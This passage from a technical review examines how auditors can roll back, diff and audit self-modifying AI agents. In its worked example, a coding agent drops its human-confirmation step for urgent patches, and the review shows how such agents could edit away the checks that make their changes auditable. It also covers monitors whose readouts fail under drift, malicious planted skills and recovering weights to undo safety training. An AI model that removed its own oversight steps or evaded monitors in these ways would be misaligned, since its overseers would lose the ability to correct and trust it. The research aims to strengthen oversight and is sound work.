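| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.72 to 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.85 |

Tallam decided beforehand to count the experiment as a success if the lower end of the interval exceeded 0.30 in both families, and it easily did.

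A second measure, the share of characters that must change to turn one answer into the other, gave even higher ratios of 0.917 and 0.954. But this measure depends heavily on length. GPT-4o mini's original answers averaged 1,580 characters, and its edited answers with memory averaged 318. That difference in length alone would produce a distance of about 0.8, even if the content were similar.

Tallam admits that even the embedding result doesn't show that memory preserved the old behaviour. The "memory" was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers, unrelated to the tasks. No version both restored the self-description and cleared the memory. Changing what a model reads can change what it writes, so the 50 items might have changed the answers even if nobody had edited the self-description.

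A stronger objection is that the ratios of 0.784 and 0.796 cannot measure a lasting effect of the edit. The memory was the same fixed text throughout, so the restored agent read exactly what an agent with that memory would have read if nobody had ever edited its self-description. The ratios compare the effect of adding 50 questions and answers with the effect of adding them and changing the self-description too.

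Ordinary variation probably inflates the ratios as well. A model often words its answer differently when it gets the same prompt twice, but the experiment compares the original answers only with themselves, which gives a distance of zero. If ordinary variation added 0.10 to each distance, removing it would lower the ratio for GPT-4o mini to about $0.049/0.096 \approx 0.51$.

### Restoring everything the model reads

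A language model behind a typical programming interface is stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the harness sends it again. Its output $y$ is a draw from

$$p_\theta(y \mid c),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $c$ for everything the harness sends. If $\theta$ and $c$ are both back to what they were, every possible output has its old probability, no matter what happened in between.

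Tallam accepts this point in the plan for a larger study of 2,700 answers. That study adds a version with the original self-description and an empty memory. Its input would match the original's byte for byte, so any difference in output could come only from random sampling. A more informative version replaces the memory with irrelevant text of the same length, which can show whether the content of the memory matters or only the presence of extra text.

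When an agent with fixed weights keeps its changed behaviour after a rollback, the rollback has not restored everything that affects that behaviour. The remaining change might be in a search index, a saved plan, a tool or a file in the agent's workspace. The provider might also have updated the model without changing its name. If the agent has trained its own weights, its developers also need an earlier checkpoint or a removable adapter to undo the training.

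Clearing everything the agent has stored would restore the original input, but like any full rollback, it would also discard the improvements. To keep them, an auditor has to find and remove only what resulted from the bad edit.

### What survives a deletion

Studies of deleted memories show how hard it is to restore the old behaviour. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) used the kind of control that Tallam's experiments lacked. They gave an agent a made-up secret, deleted the record of it, and compared the agent with an otherwise matched one that had never seen the secret. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single query recovered the secret from the first agent in about two thirds of cases and never from the second, so the exposure must have been the cause.

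Agents built on three model families reconstructed the secret exactly in 62% to 99% of cases when only its separately stored parts and a public rule for combining them remained.

Deleted information can survive in a summary, but *MemCut* (2026) finds that much of it survives even without one. After the record that disclosed a fact was deleted, assistants answered fewer questions about it correctly, yet 85% to 99% of the facts were still recoverable from the rest of the memory. Only 1.8% of the remaining evidence was in the same session as the disclosure. Finding and deleting related records as well still left 48% to 86% of the facts recoverable. Even in a system that stored only the raw conversation, the figure was 59% to 62%.

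The coding agent could have the same problem. If someone deleted its note that urgent fixes need no second confirmation, there would still be dozens of records of unconfirmed fixes that went well, and the agent could draw the same lesson from them again.

However, being able to recover a fact is different from acting on it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between content that remains readable, influence on decisions, and material from which someone could reconstruct what was deleted. The deletion experiments measure whether information can be recovered, but the auditor mainly wants to know whether it still influences decisions.

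Telling an agent to ignore a change works much less well than removing it. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, had three small language models answer questions as if everything after a certain point in a long conversation had never happened. When the models received only that instruction, they scored 1% to 3% on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. When the system restored a snapshot of the whole memory from that point, they scored 31% to 39%. More capable models might follow the instruction better, but when Shao and colleagues used instructions to repair their agents, they also recovered only part of what the agents had lost.

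Restoring a snapshot requires knowing which one to restore. When users described the version they wanted in ordinary language, Su and colleagues' system chose the right one first in only 20.5% of cases on the same set of conversations. After a rollback, the system also deletes every later version, which would destroy much of the auditor's evidence.

### Repairing what descends from a change

A more selective repair uses records of which items were derived from which. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a stored item is deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a change to a tool. Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available for use. Their own method first withdraws everything derived from the changed item, which brings the figure to zero. That result follows from the design and holds only if the records are complete.

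Withdrawal may also remove much of the agent's useful experience along with the fault. After deletions, the method restored working replacements for only 22.4% of the repairable items on one benchmark and 5.1% on another.

A repair that works immediately may not last. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, planted faulty memories in 150 shopping, travel and customer-service cases. They identified the faulty memories for each repair method, then checked whether the agent gave the right answer. For the cases that passed, they reran the last request with the repaired memory. The fourth column below combines the two results.

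| Repair | Right after repair | Of those, wrong on the second run | Right both times | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Remove faults, redo only the steps behind the answer | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Remove faults, redo most steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

Clearing the memory did badly because it also removed good information. The most selective repair looked best at first but fell behind both broader repairs on the second run. It did worst with stale records (those that should already have been updated or deleted), where 78.1% of repaired cases failed again. Redoing most of the agent's steps gave the most lasting repair but took about four times as many model calls.

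Even this experiment hardly tested the repair of items derived from a faulty memory. Of 143 stored items that might have had such an origin, 141 also had independent support, and the selective method withdrew none of them.

In their October 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues conclude that there is still little evidence on repairing the descendants of a bad update, or on what happens when the agent resumes modifying itself. Of the twelve groups of benchmarks and evaluations they compare, none fully tests rollback and only two test it in part. *Always-On Agents* also found no work that formally describes how a deletion should spread to summaries, indexes and later actions.

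Some attacks in the survey show that a change's descendants can survive when the original is deleted. In one study, agents with access to eight planted malicious skills wrote between 31 and 64 new ones that copied the same pattern. Deleting the original eight would have left all the copies in place. In another study, 80% of attacks that worked through a learned skill still succeeded after the records the agent had learned it from were deleted.

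Chen and colleagues point out that recovery is harder to demonstrate than an attack. One successful route proves that an attack works, but a repair has to cover every place from which the bad influence could return. They recommend that anyone reporting a recovery should list the descendants they repaired and tested, and those they could not inspect. They also recommend letting the agent keep modifying itself for a set number of updates and then repeating the tests. The coding agent might pass a test on the day someone restores its confirmation step, then reread its old notes about fast fixes a week later and propose the same edit again.

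## Can an auditor work out what changed and why?

To undo a bad edit and keep the good ones, an auditor has to know which edit was bad. This involves three tasks: finding the differences between two versions of a system, finding which difference causes a behaviour, and finding which past update introduced that behaviour. Researchers have made good progress on the first task and some on the second. The third is the hardest, partly because the number of possible explanations grows quickly with the number of edits.

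### The cost of testing every explanation

Suppose the event log leaves 40 accepted edits that could have removed the coding agent's confirmation step. The auditor can undo one edit at a time, replay the incident and see whether the agent asks a human. At one minute per replay, this takes 40 minutes. But if two edits were each enough to remove the step, undoing only one won't restore it, so the auditor also has to test all $40 \times 39/2 = 780$ pairs, which takes 13 hours. Larger groups could be responsible too, and testing every subset would take about two million years, because there are $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion. Each test also needs several repeats because the model's answers vary.

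An auditor with a saved copy of every version can find where a behaviour changed by repeatedly halving the range of versions to search. If version 20 asks for confirmation and version 40 doesn't, this takes at most five tests, provided the behaviour changed only once. But the search finds only the edit that completed the change. Edit 31 might have removed the confirmation step only because edit 12 had already classed one supplier's patches as low-risk.

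The result also depends on how the auditor removes an edit. Deleting edit 12 from the final agent shows whether the agent still depends on it. Returning to version 11 and letting the agent continue without edit 12 shows whether the later edits depended on it, but the agent would then propose different edits, so the auditor would be studying a different history.

### Comparing two versions

A file comparison lists every changed line in an agent's instructions. Subtracting a model's old weights from its new ones is just as easy, but it produces billions of numbers that mean little to a reader. Researchers therefore compare how the two versions of the model process the same text, an approach called model diffing.

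In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models and their fine-tuned descendants on the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts. They averaged the difference between each pair's activations, the numbers a network computes in its layers as it processes an input. They then translated this average into words, and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what the model had learned. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers, the translated words included "cat" and "kitty".

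The team gave these results to an AI agent that could also send five prompts to both models. This agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the results gave a largely correct and specific description of the training for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

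All 33 models had trained on one narrow subject, and the traces seem to be a form of overfitting to it. When the team mixed the training text with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent reliably identified more than the general topic. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A self-modifying agent that learns from months of varied work would probably resemble these harder cases.

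The comparison still worked when the team used a version of the original model from before its chat training, which is useful to an auditor who has lost the latest checkpoint. However, the narrow training dominated the result, so the method may reveal a recent, concentrated change and miss broader changes that came before it.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) uses only the models' output scores. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method finds the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts which of these tokens appear most often. It identified more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as training text.

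Diff Mining was also tested on a 70-billion-parameter model with 52 false beliefs about what reward models (systems that score answers during training) prefer. The model had then been trained to hide these beliefs. In an earlier exercise with such a model, some human teams failed to uncover its secret even after tens of hours. A single pass of Diff Mining produced words related to at least a third of the beliefs. One was "chocolate", which matched a belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where it is inappropriate.

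A word like this gives an auditor a lead, but it doesn't describe the behaviour. The words that appear also depend on the text used for the comparison. Words for colours appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text, because the relevant belief concerned answers in Spanish. For the coding agent, a comparison on ordinary web text might never bring up security patches with missing monitoring data.

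An auditor may not have the earlier version. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that Google replaced the model behind the name gemini-3.7-flash between two rounds of testing. Google documented the switch, but anyone running an agent on that model would have needed to notice it, and could no longer query the old version under the same name.

### From a difference to a cause

A crosscoder is a tool for finding which internal features two models share. It learns a dictionary of features, each with one vector for the original model and another for the fine-tuned one, and tries to rebuild both models' activations from a few features at a time. The lengths of the two vectors show where a feature belongs:

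$$R = \frac{\|d^{\text{original}}\|}{\|d^{\text{original}}\| + \|d^{\text{fine-tuned}}\|}.$$

If the lengths are 0.1 and 0.9, then $R = 0.1$ and the feature belongs mostly to the fine-tuned model. A value near 0.5 means both models use it.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes, because a rarely used feature contributes little to reconstructing the activations. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reserve most of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and also train it to predict the difference between them. To test whether features cause the trained behaviour, they add or subtract each of the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model while the model writes. This strengthened or weakened the behaviour in all 10 test models. One feature, for example, controlled a toxic persona.

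This is much better evidence than a list of differences, but it shows only that a feature can produce the behaviour, not that it did so in a particular incident. The feature may not be new either. Kassem and colleagues cite earlier work in which a direction that controlled misaligned behaviour already existed in the original model, and fine-tuning only made the model use it reliably.

Drift makes it harder to work out what changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and that dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. It recommends treating each apparently new feature as a hypothesis. After a long period of self-modification, an auditor could have many such hypotheses to check, most of them about harmless changes.

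Crosscoders can compare models that don't share a common ancestor. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used them to compare a Llama model with a Qwen model. An auditor without the agent's original version could therefore compare the agent with an unrelated model, but would have to separate the agent's changes to itself from all the other differences between the two.

### Finding the update responsible

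An auditor who has all the checkpoints but not their labels first has to put them back in order. This can be fairly easy with access to the weights. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) aimed to work out which model descends from which using weights alone. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, used distances between weights to find every parent–child link in their test families, though these distances don't show which model came first.

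Their own method needs only the probability that each model assigns to given answers. Fine-tuning on a task makes the answers in its training data more probable, and later versions partly inherit this. For a possible parent $f$ and child $m$, let $\delta_\tau$ be the average rise in log-probability per token on task $\tau$ from $f$ to $m$. The score is

$$s(f \to m) = \delta_{(1)} - \max\big(\delta_{(2)}, |\delta_{\min}|\big),$$

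where $\delta_{(1)}$ and $\delta_{(2)}$ are the two largest values and $\delta_{\min}$ is the smallest. If the child has just learned translation, its true parent might give 0.60 for translation and at most 0.02 for anything else, a score of 0.58. A grandparent would also lack the task learned in between. If that task gave 0.50, the grandparent's score would be only 0.10. The method then chooses the family tree with the highest total score.

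On 25 families of seven or nine models each, this method found the correct parent 74% of the time when it could use the training examples. A simpler variant reached 84%, while guessing would be right at most 17% of the time. With fresh examples of the same tasks instead, the best result was 56%. Both variants assume that the auditor has every intermediate version and a complete list of the training tasks. A perfect family tree would show only the order of the versions, so the auditor would still have to test them to find out when the behaviour changed.

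Data attribution aims to go further and identify the training examples behind a behaviour. The exact approach is to repeat the training without an example and see what changes, which a complete training log makes possible, but this brings back the problem of counting replays. A cheaper estimate uses gradients. In the simplest form of training, an update on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, where $L$ is the loss. It therefore changes the loss on a later decision $q$ by about

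$$-\eta\, \nabla L(q) \cdot \nabla L(z).$$

If $\eta = 0.01$ and the product of the gradients is 5, the update lowers the loss on that decision by about 0.05, making the decision more likely. An auditor can add up these effects over all the updates to estimate how much each example contributed to the decision.

The gradients depend on the weights at the time of each update, so the estimate requires checkpoints saved during training. The estimate also leaves out any effect an example had by changing what the model learned later. This is a serious omission for a self-modifying agent, which produces much of its own training data. The auditor might trace the hasty patch to a record of an earlier hasty patch that went well, and would then have to work out why the agent made the earlier one.

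### Recovering a lost original

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that it is sometimes possible to recover the original weights without a copy of them. Their method requires several models that other people have fine-tuned separately from the same original, using low-rank adapters that they then merged into the weights. Each descendant has weights

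$$W_i' = W + M_i,$$

where $W$ is the shared original and $M_i$ is a change of rank at most $r$, meaning that it combines no more than $r$ independent patterns. The method alternates between estimating the original and estimating the changes.

1. Take the average of the descendants' weights as a first guess at $W$.
2. Subtract the guess from each descendant and keep the $r$ strongest patterns in the difference as an estimate of $M_i$.
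3. Subtract each estimated change from its descendant and average the results to get a better guess at $W$.
4. Repeat until the guess settles.

This method recovers a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards, with very small errors. Horwitz and colleagues present it as an attack because it can undo safety training.

The method wouldn't help much with the coding agent, whose versions form a single chain, each adding one change to the last. Every version after the original contains the first change, so version 1 explains them at least as well as the original does, and the equations don't show where the chain began. The method would be useful if the developer had run several copies of the agent and let each one modify itself separately, as long as the changes stayed low-rank.

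| Method | Does it need the original? | Other requirements | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | Yes, though an older version may do | Access to activations | 33 models with narrow, deliberate training |
| Delta-Crosscoder (Kassem and colleagues) | Yes | Activations on about 200 million tokens | 10 models with narrow, deliberate training |
| Diff Mining (Kocher and colleagues) | Yes | Output scores and a shared tokenizer | Deliberately trained models, some with mixed data |
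| Lineage from probabilities (Ogawa and colleagues) | Yes, and every version in between | A list of training tasks | 25 small families, one task per step |
| Weight recovery (Horwitz and colleagues) | No | Several separate low-rank descendants | Image and language models |

None of these test models chose its own changes. In most cases the researchers also knew what the training had added to the model. That let them grade the answers, but it also made the changes more distinct than an agent's own edits are likely to be.

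### Readouts that go out of date

An auditor could also monitor an agent with a readout, a simple formula for inferring something from the agent's activations, such as whether it has classed a patch as risky. But drift can make a readout fitted to the approved version useless on later versions.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, explain why with a linear network. Its first layer $W_1$ turns an input $x$ into hidden activations, and its second layer $W_2$ turns those into an output. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

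$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)x,$$

so the network can transform its hidden activations by $Q$ without changing its output, provided the second layer compensates. A fixed readout doesn't compensate. If the hidden activations were $(x, 0)$, a readout that takes the first number recovers $x$. After a quarter turn they are $(0, x)$, and the same readout always gives zero.

In the simulations, the network drifted along its solution manifold, the set of configurations that solve the task. Its output stayed correct, but a decoder fitted at the start soon failed. A newly fitted decoder can succeed, and the network's own second layer is one. But this applies only to information that the output depends on. The network can lose any other information, and no new decoder can then recover it.

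Braun and colleagues imposed this random walk, so their result doesn't show how quickly ordinary training would break a readout. They also show that nonlinear networks have similar freedom. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they rearranged the hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing how the network classified any of its training images.

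If a linear network performs its task with the smallest possible weights, drift can only rotate or reflect its hidden activations. These changes preserve how similar the activations for different inputs are to each other, so an auditor could track those similarities instead. For other networks, the auditor has to refit the readout regularly, using examples labelled independently of the old readout.

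### What no general procedure can decide

No program can take any two computer programs, such as two versions of an agent, and always determine whether they behave the same way. To see why, take any program $p$ and build two others. $A$ runs $p$ to the end and then outputs 0, while $B$ outputs 0 immediately. $A$ and $B$ compute the same function if and only if $p$ eventually stops. A procedure that could compare any two programs could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what a program computes, except those that all programs have or that none has.

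Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the program that $x$ turns into after one update. For a broad class of update rules, no algorithm can decide for every $x$ whether

$$x \text{ is safe} \iff \Phi(x) \text{ is safe}.$$

The proof treats "the update leaves its safety status unchanged" as another property of what $x$ computes. Some programs have this property and others don't, so Rice's theorem applies.

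The paper then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe now will still be safe after the next update. Its own example shows that this doesn't follow. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update makes it answer at most one. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that predicts "unsafe" for every program known to be safe is always right. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program was safe before the update.

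The paper is wrong to extend its conclusion to all systems that keep changing what they compute, but the conclusion does hold for some of them. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 when given 0, and the updated program outputs 0 only after the old program finishes running on the input 1. A safe program then stays safe after the update only if its old version stops on 1, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will.

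The theorem applies even less to the coding agent, because it covers programs with unlimited inputs and the agent has finite memory and a maximum input length. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe. In principle, an auditor could also compare two versions by trying every input, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ different inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to test.

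A known history makes the problem much easier. The auditor has 200 changes to examine and one patch to explain, and can run each saved version on that patch with a time limit. The auditor can also prove things about some edits, such as that renaming a variable throughout a program leaves its behaviour unchanged. The theorem rules out a checker that works for every possible rewrite, but an auditor can still investigate this agent.

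### Audit debt

In practice, the auditor's problem is more often that the necessary evidence is missing or out of date. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%.

They also describe a problem they call audit debt. An agent checks a lesson when it stores it, and each later use relies on that check even though conditions may have changed. If an agent stores 50 lessons and uses each one 100 times, 5,000 uses rely on 50 checks. The coding agent's note about installing urgent patches immediately might have been good advice while all the monitoring worked. The log would show that the note passed its check, but not that the check no longer applied during the outage.

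Some existing systems restrict which past experiences an agent may reuse, some record the links between notes, and some store routines in a form that people can read. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each self-modification on a benchmark, but doesn't repeat the test when later tasks differ. Ding and colleagues found no memory store that combined all these safeguards, and no procedure for rechecking each entry under the conditions in which an agent reuses it. They add that an agent that can edit its own selection rules could remove the checks that made its earlier changes auditable.

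One remedy would be to store the conditions of each check with the lesson. If the note about urgent patches had recorded that it passed its check with full monitoring, the outage could have triggered a new check before the agent used the note, and the auditor would have known where to look first.

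## What do limits on change cost?

Limiting how much an agent changes makes it easier to audit but may block improvements. Some builders of self-modifying agents expect limits to prevent most of the improvement, because nobody can predict which changes will help. Others expect unlimited change to undo earlier improvements, because each edit can damage something that already worked. Experiments mostly test rules that require evidence before an agent keeps a change. There is much less evidence about limits on how far a system may move from its original state.

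### Replaying old cases before keeping a rule

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* describes software that monitors an agent's scores as it works. When a score stalls or drops, the agent can investigate and write itself a rule, such as "check a file's path before deleting it". The rule takes effect on trial and stays only if it passes a gate that the agent cannot edit.

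1. The gate selects up to three recorded sessions with the failure that prompted the rule, and up to two "protected" sessions that contain something the agent did well.
2. It replays them with the new rule and scores them again, on a scale from 0 to 1, for qualities such as task completion and correct use of tools.
3. It rejects the rule if any score in any session falls by 0.05 or more.
4. Otherwise, it keeps the rule if the score that prompted it rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions.

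When a task cannot be replayed, the gate checks the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes rarer. This test is weaker and cannot detect damage elsewhere.

The experiment compared agents with and without this layer in 16 matched pairs, using four models on four sets of tasks. The average task score was higher with the layer in all 16 pairs, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. In the larger of these, GPT-5.6 Terra's score on 166 AppWorld tasks rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Such a consistent result is hard to explain by chance, but most of the gains are small. The comparison also doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because the agents without the layer did not modify themselves at all. The researchers planned a version that would accept every rule immediately, but did not run it.

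The agents proposed 2,306 rules and kept 1,244. The gate used replay to decide on 803 of the proposed rules, keeping 420 and rejecting 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 fixed the failure they were written for but damaged protected behaviour in replay. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept those 211 as well, and they would have made up a third of the 631 rules it accepted.

Some of that harm is probably noise, because an agent's performance varies from run to run. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reran tasks that an agent had solved at every attempt and found that, with an identical memory, the agent no longer solved 25.9% of them every time. On the other hand, two protected sessions cannot reveal most side effects. The hypothetical coding agent's confirmation step would be safe only if one of those sessions happened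 to require it and asking raised the score.

Protecting past behaviour can also preserve outdated habits. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) changed one rule in an agent's environment, then gave the agent a new task. Two candidate sets of instructions improved its performance on the new task, but each made it worse at one earlier task. A gate that forbids any regression would reject both, even if the earlier task no longer reflected how the environment worked.

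Running the agents with the checking layer cost 1.72 times as much as running them without it. Each attempt also took between 2 and almost 9 times as long in the per-run figures, although the paper's summary gives a range of 1.7 to 7. Most of the delay came from waiting for the agent's work to be scored after every turn.

### Demanding statistical evidence

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, ask how much evidence should be necessary before an agent adopts a change to its harness. They separate the tasks the agent fails from those it already does well. Suppose it fails 30% of its tasks, and a change may shift its average result on the others by up to 0.05. At worst, the change costs $0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.035$ of the overall score, so it must add more than that through the failed tasks. In general, a change is sure to help if

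$$\lambda > (1-Z)\,\delta,$$

where $Z$ is the failure rate, $\lambda$ is the least that the change adds to the overall score through failed tasks, and $\delta$ is the most that it shifts the average result on the rest.

Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so a gate has to estimate them from a sample of tasks. Cai and colleagues' main rule (unrelated to the two-gate rule for capacity, despite the shared name) requires a gain large enough to cover both the possible loss and the sampling error. If their assumptions hold, an adopted change is very likely to be a real improvement.

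This caution limits how far the agent can improve. Suppose each task counts as a success or a failure, $\delta$ is 0.05, and the sampling errors add up to 0.02. Once the agent succeeds on about 93% of tasks, the rule can't approve any more changes, because the remaining failures are too few to offset the loss it has to allow for. A second rule, which measures each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst, can approve improvements beyond that point. But more evidence is needed as the score approaches its maximum. For a given failure rate, halving the room for improvement doubles the minimum number of test runs that the theory requires in the worst case.

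Cai and colleagues tested a gate of this kind on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 288 modifications, in groups of four, to the program that organises its work. The gate tested each modification on 48 tasks. It accepted a modification only if the results gave enough confidence that it added at least 0.05 to the overall score by solving previously failed tasks and lost no more than half of the earlier successes. The researchers then ran every valid modification three times on each of 56 other tasks.

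In this second test, 95 modifications appeared to meet a similar target. The gate had accepted two and rejected the other 93.

That number overstates the loss. The 95 qualified on estimates that made no allowance for chance, and meeting the target did not guarantee an overall improvement. The target allowed an average shift of 0.5 on tasks that the agent already did well. If those made up 30% of all tasks, the possible loss would be 0.15, three times the required gain.

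The researchers looked more closely at three rejected modifications that had done well in an initial round of the second test. Only one met the target with 95% confidence across all three. It succeeded in 89 of 168 runs, compared with 56 for the existing agent. In the original validation it had newly solved 7 of 48 tasks, or 14.6%, but the lower confidence limit was 3.8%, below the required 5%. With 14 of 96 tasks, the same share, that limit would have been about 6%. A larger sample would probably have saved this improvement, so its loss was due more to the expense of testing than to an unavoidable effect of limits on change.

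*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how much improvement is lost when edits must pass a strict test. A small Qwen2.5 model solved problems using instructions that contained a harmful sentence, and a separate language model proposed edits to those instructions. Removing the sentence would raise the small model's accuracy by about 0.18. An ordinary gate, which kept any edit with a better score, gained the full 0.18, but 17% of the edits it kept were harmful. The strict test gained 0.14, or 78% of what was available, and kept no harmful edits. When no real improvement was available, the ordinary gate still kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them were no better than what they replaced. The strict test kept fewer than one per run, so an auditor would have had far fewer changes to examine.

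A stricter test for accepting edits can even raise an agent's final score. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared two gates for edits to an agent's instructions, with the same system proposing the edits. One gate kept any edit that raised the average score. The other counted the tasks each edit newly solved (wins) and newly broke (losses), and kept the edit only if it had more wins than chance would explain. Eight wins and no losses would pass, but five wins and three losses would not, because eight tosses of a fair coin give at least five heads 36% of the time. Across five benchmarks and four models, the stricter gate produced the higher final score in all 20 combinations, by an average of 8.73 points. The advantage was greatest on the benchmarks where edits accepted by the looser gate had broken the most previously solved tasks.

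These results are compatible. A strict gate does little harm when most proposals are noise, because it mainly discards bad edits. It does more harm when real improvements are small and there are few tasks to demonstrate them on.

### When approved changes add up

Even a good gate checks changes one at a time, so it can miss changes that are harmless separately but harmful together. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* reports a possible case. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna was 0.017 ahead of its unmodified counterpart in the first quarter of the tasks but 0.016 behind in the last. By then, its active rules had grown from 13 to 70, and its input per turn was about two and a half times as long as the unmodified agent's.

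The system also had a guard that retested the whole set of rules, but only on recorded failures, and it looked for drops of at least 0.05 in a single case. It could miss a small decline spread over many tasks. The rules may have contradicted each other, or the growing collection may have distracted the model.

Of the five runs tracked this way, only this one clearly declined. Three of the others improved over time, and the fourth declined less clearly while its number of rules stayed the same. With five runs, there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one would show a trend this strong by luck.

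Other studies make the explanation more plausible. *SkillZip* (2026) found that agents' instructions grew to about 5.2 times their original length over five rounds of self-modification, as repeated rules and narrow exceptions accumulated. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes how individually reasonable edits can push a general rule towards the most recent case. In one example, a rule for a specific kind of spreadsheet calculation was drifting towards general advice to write executable code.

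Edits can also affect tasks that an agent has not yet encountered. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), agents rewrote a shared set of instructions while working on database queries. One method lowered performance by up to 6.8 points on different tasks that often require the agent to ask for missing information before acting. A gate that tested only database queries would not have detected the loss.

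Limits on individual changes can quickly stop limiting the total change. Cai and colleagues bound the average change in an agent's results on each task, relative to the original agent, but the bound grows with every adoption. Suppose the agent starts with a 30% failure rate that stays about the same, every change must add 0.05 through failed tasks, and $\delta$ is 0.05. With no sampling error, the bound is 0.62 after one adoption and 0.94 after two. After three it exceeds 1, the largest change possible, and so rules out nothing. The overall score is still guaranteed to rise with each adoption, but the agent could end up succeeding and failing on very different tasks than the original did.

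### Stopping at a drift threshold

A limit on total drift addresses accumulation directly. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried one on Qwen3-8B, a small language model that repeatedly revised its answers in response to feedback. After each cycle, they compared the new answer with the first one and calculated a "Goal Drift Index":

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}.$$

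Each term measures one kind of difference, with 0 meaning no change. The distribution term compares the spread of recent answers with the original spread, and the structure term covers features such as length and layout. If the four differences were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the index would be about 0.38. The weights and the threshold of 0.44 came from a small set of examples that people had labelled for drift. Revision stopped if the index passed the threshold, if quality stopped improving, if the answer broke all its safety and format rules, or if a relapse seemed likely.

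The experiment used 63 tasks of each type and allowed up to 20 cycles per task.

| Tasks | First score | Final score | Average drift | Reported gain per unit of drift | Average gain divided by average drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| School mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

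Scores rose by 18.3% for code, 16.8% for mathematics and 3.8% for truthfulness. Answers in the truthfulness tasks broke the rules 170 times, mostly by making things up, while answers in the code and mathematics tasks never did.

Sahoo and colleagues report that the gain per unit of drift began near 1.0, fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third cycle, and then levelled off. If these figures are right, the drift required for each improvement rises at first and then stops rising. They suggest stopping after five to seven cycles.

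However, the figures may be wrong. The paper defines the ratio as the gain in quality divided by the drift, but the values it reports are far higher than the average gains and drifts imply, especially for truthfulness. It also gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The general finding that truthfulness was harder to improve holds under either calculation.

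Using this index as a limit is also a problem because a corrected answer has to differ from the wrong answer it replaces, so some of the measured drift is improvement. Average drift stayed below the threshold for all three types of task, and there was no comparison without the safeguards, so the experiment can't show how much improvement or harm the limit prevented. The experiment also concerns successive answers to one question, with no lasting change to the model's weights or instructions.

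### Free and limited agents side by side

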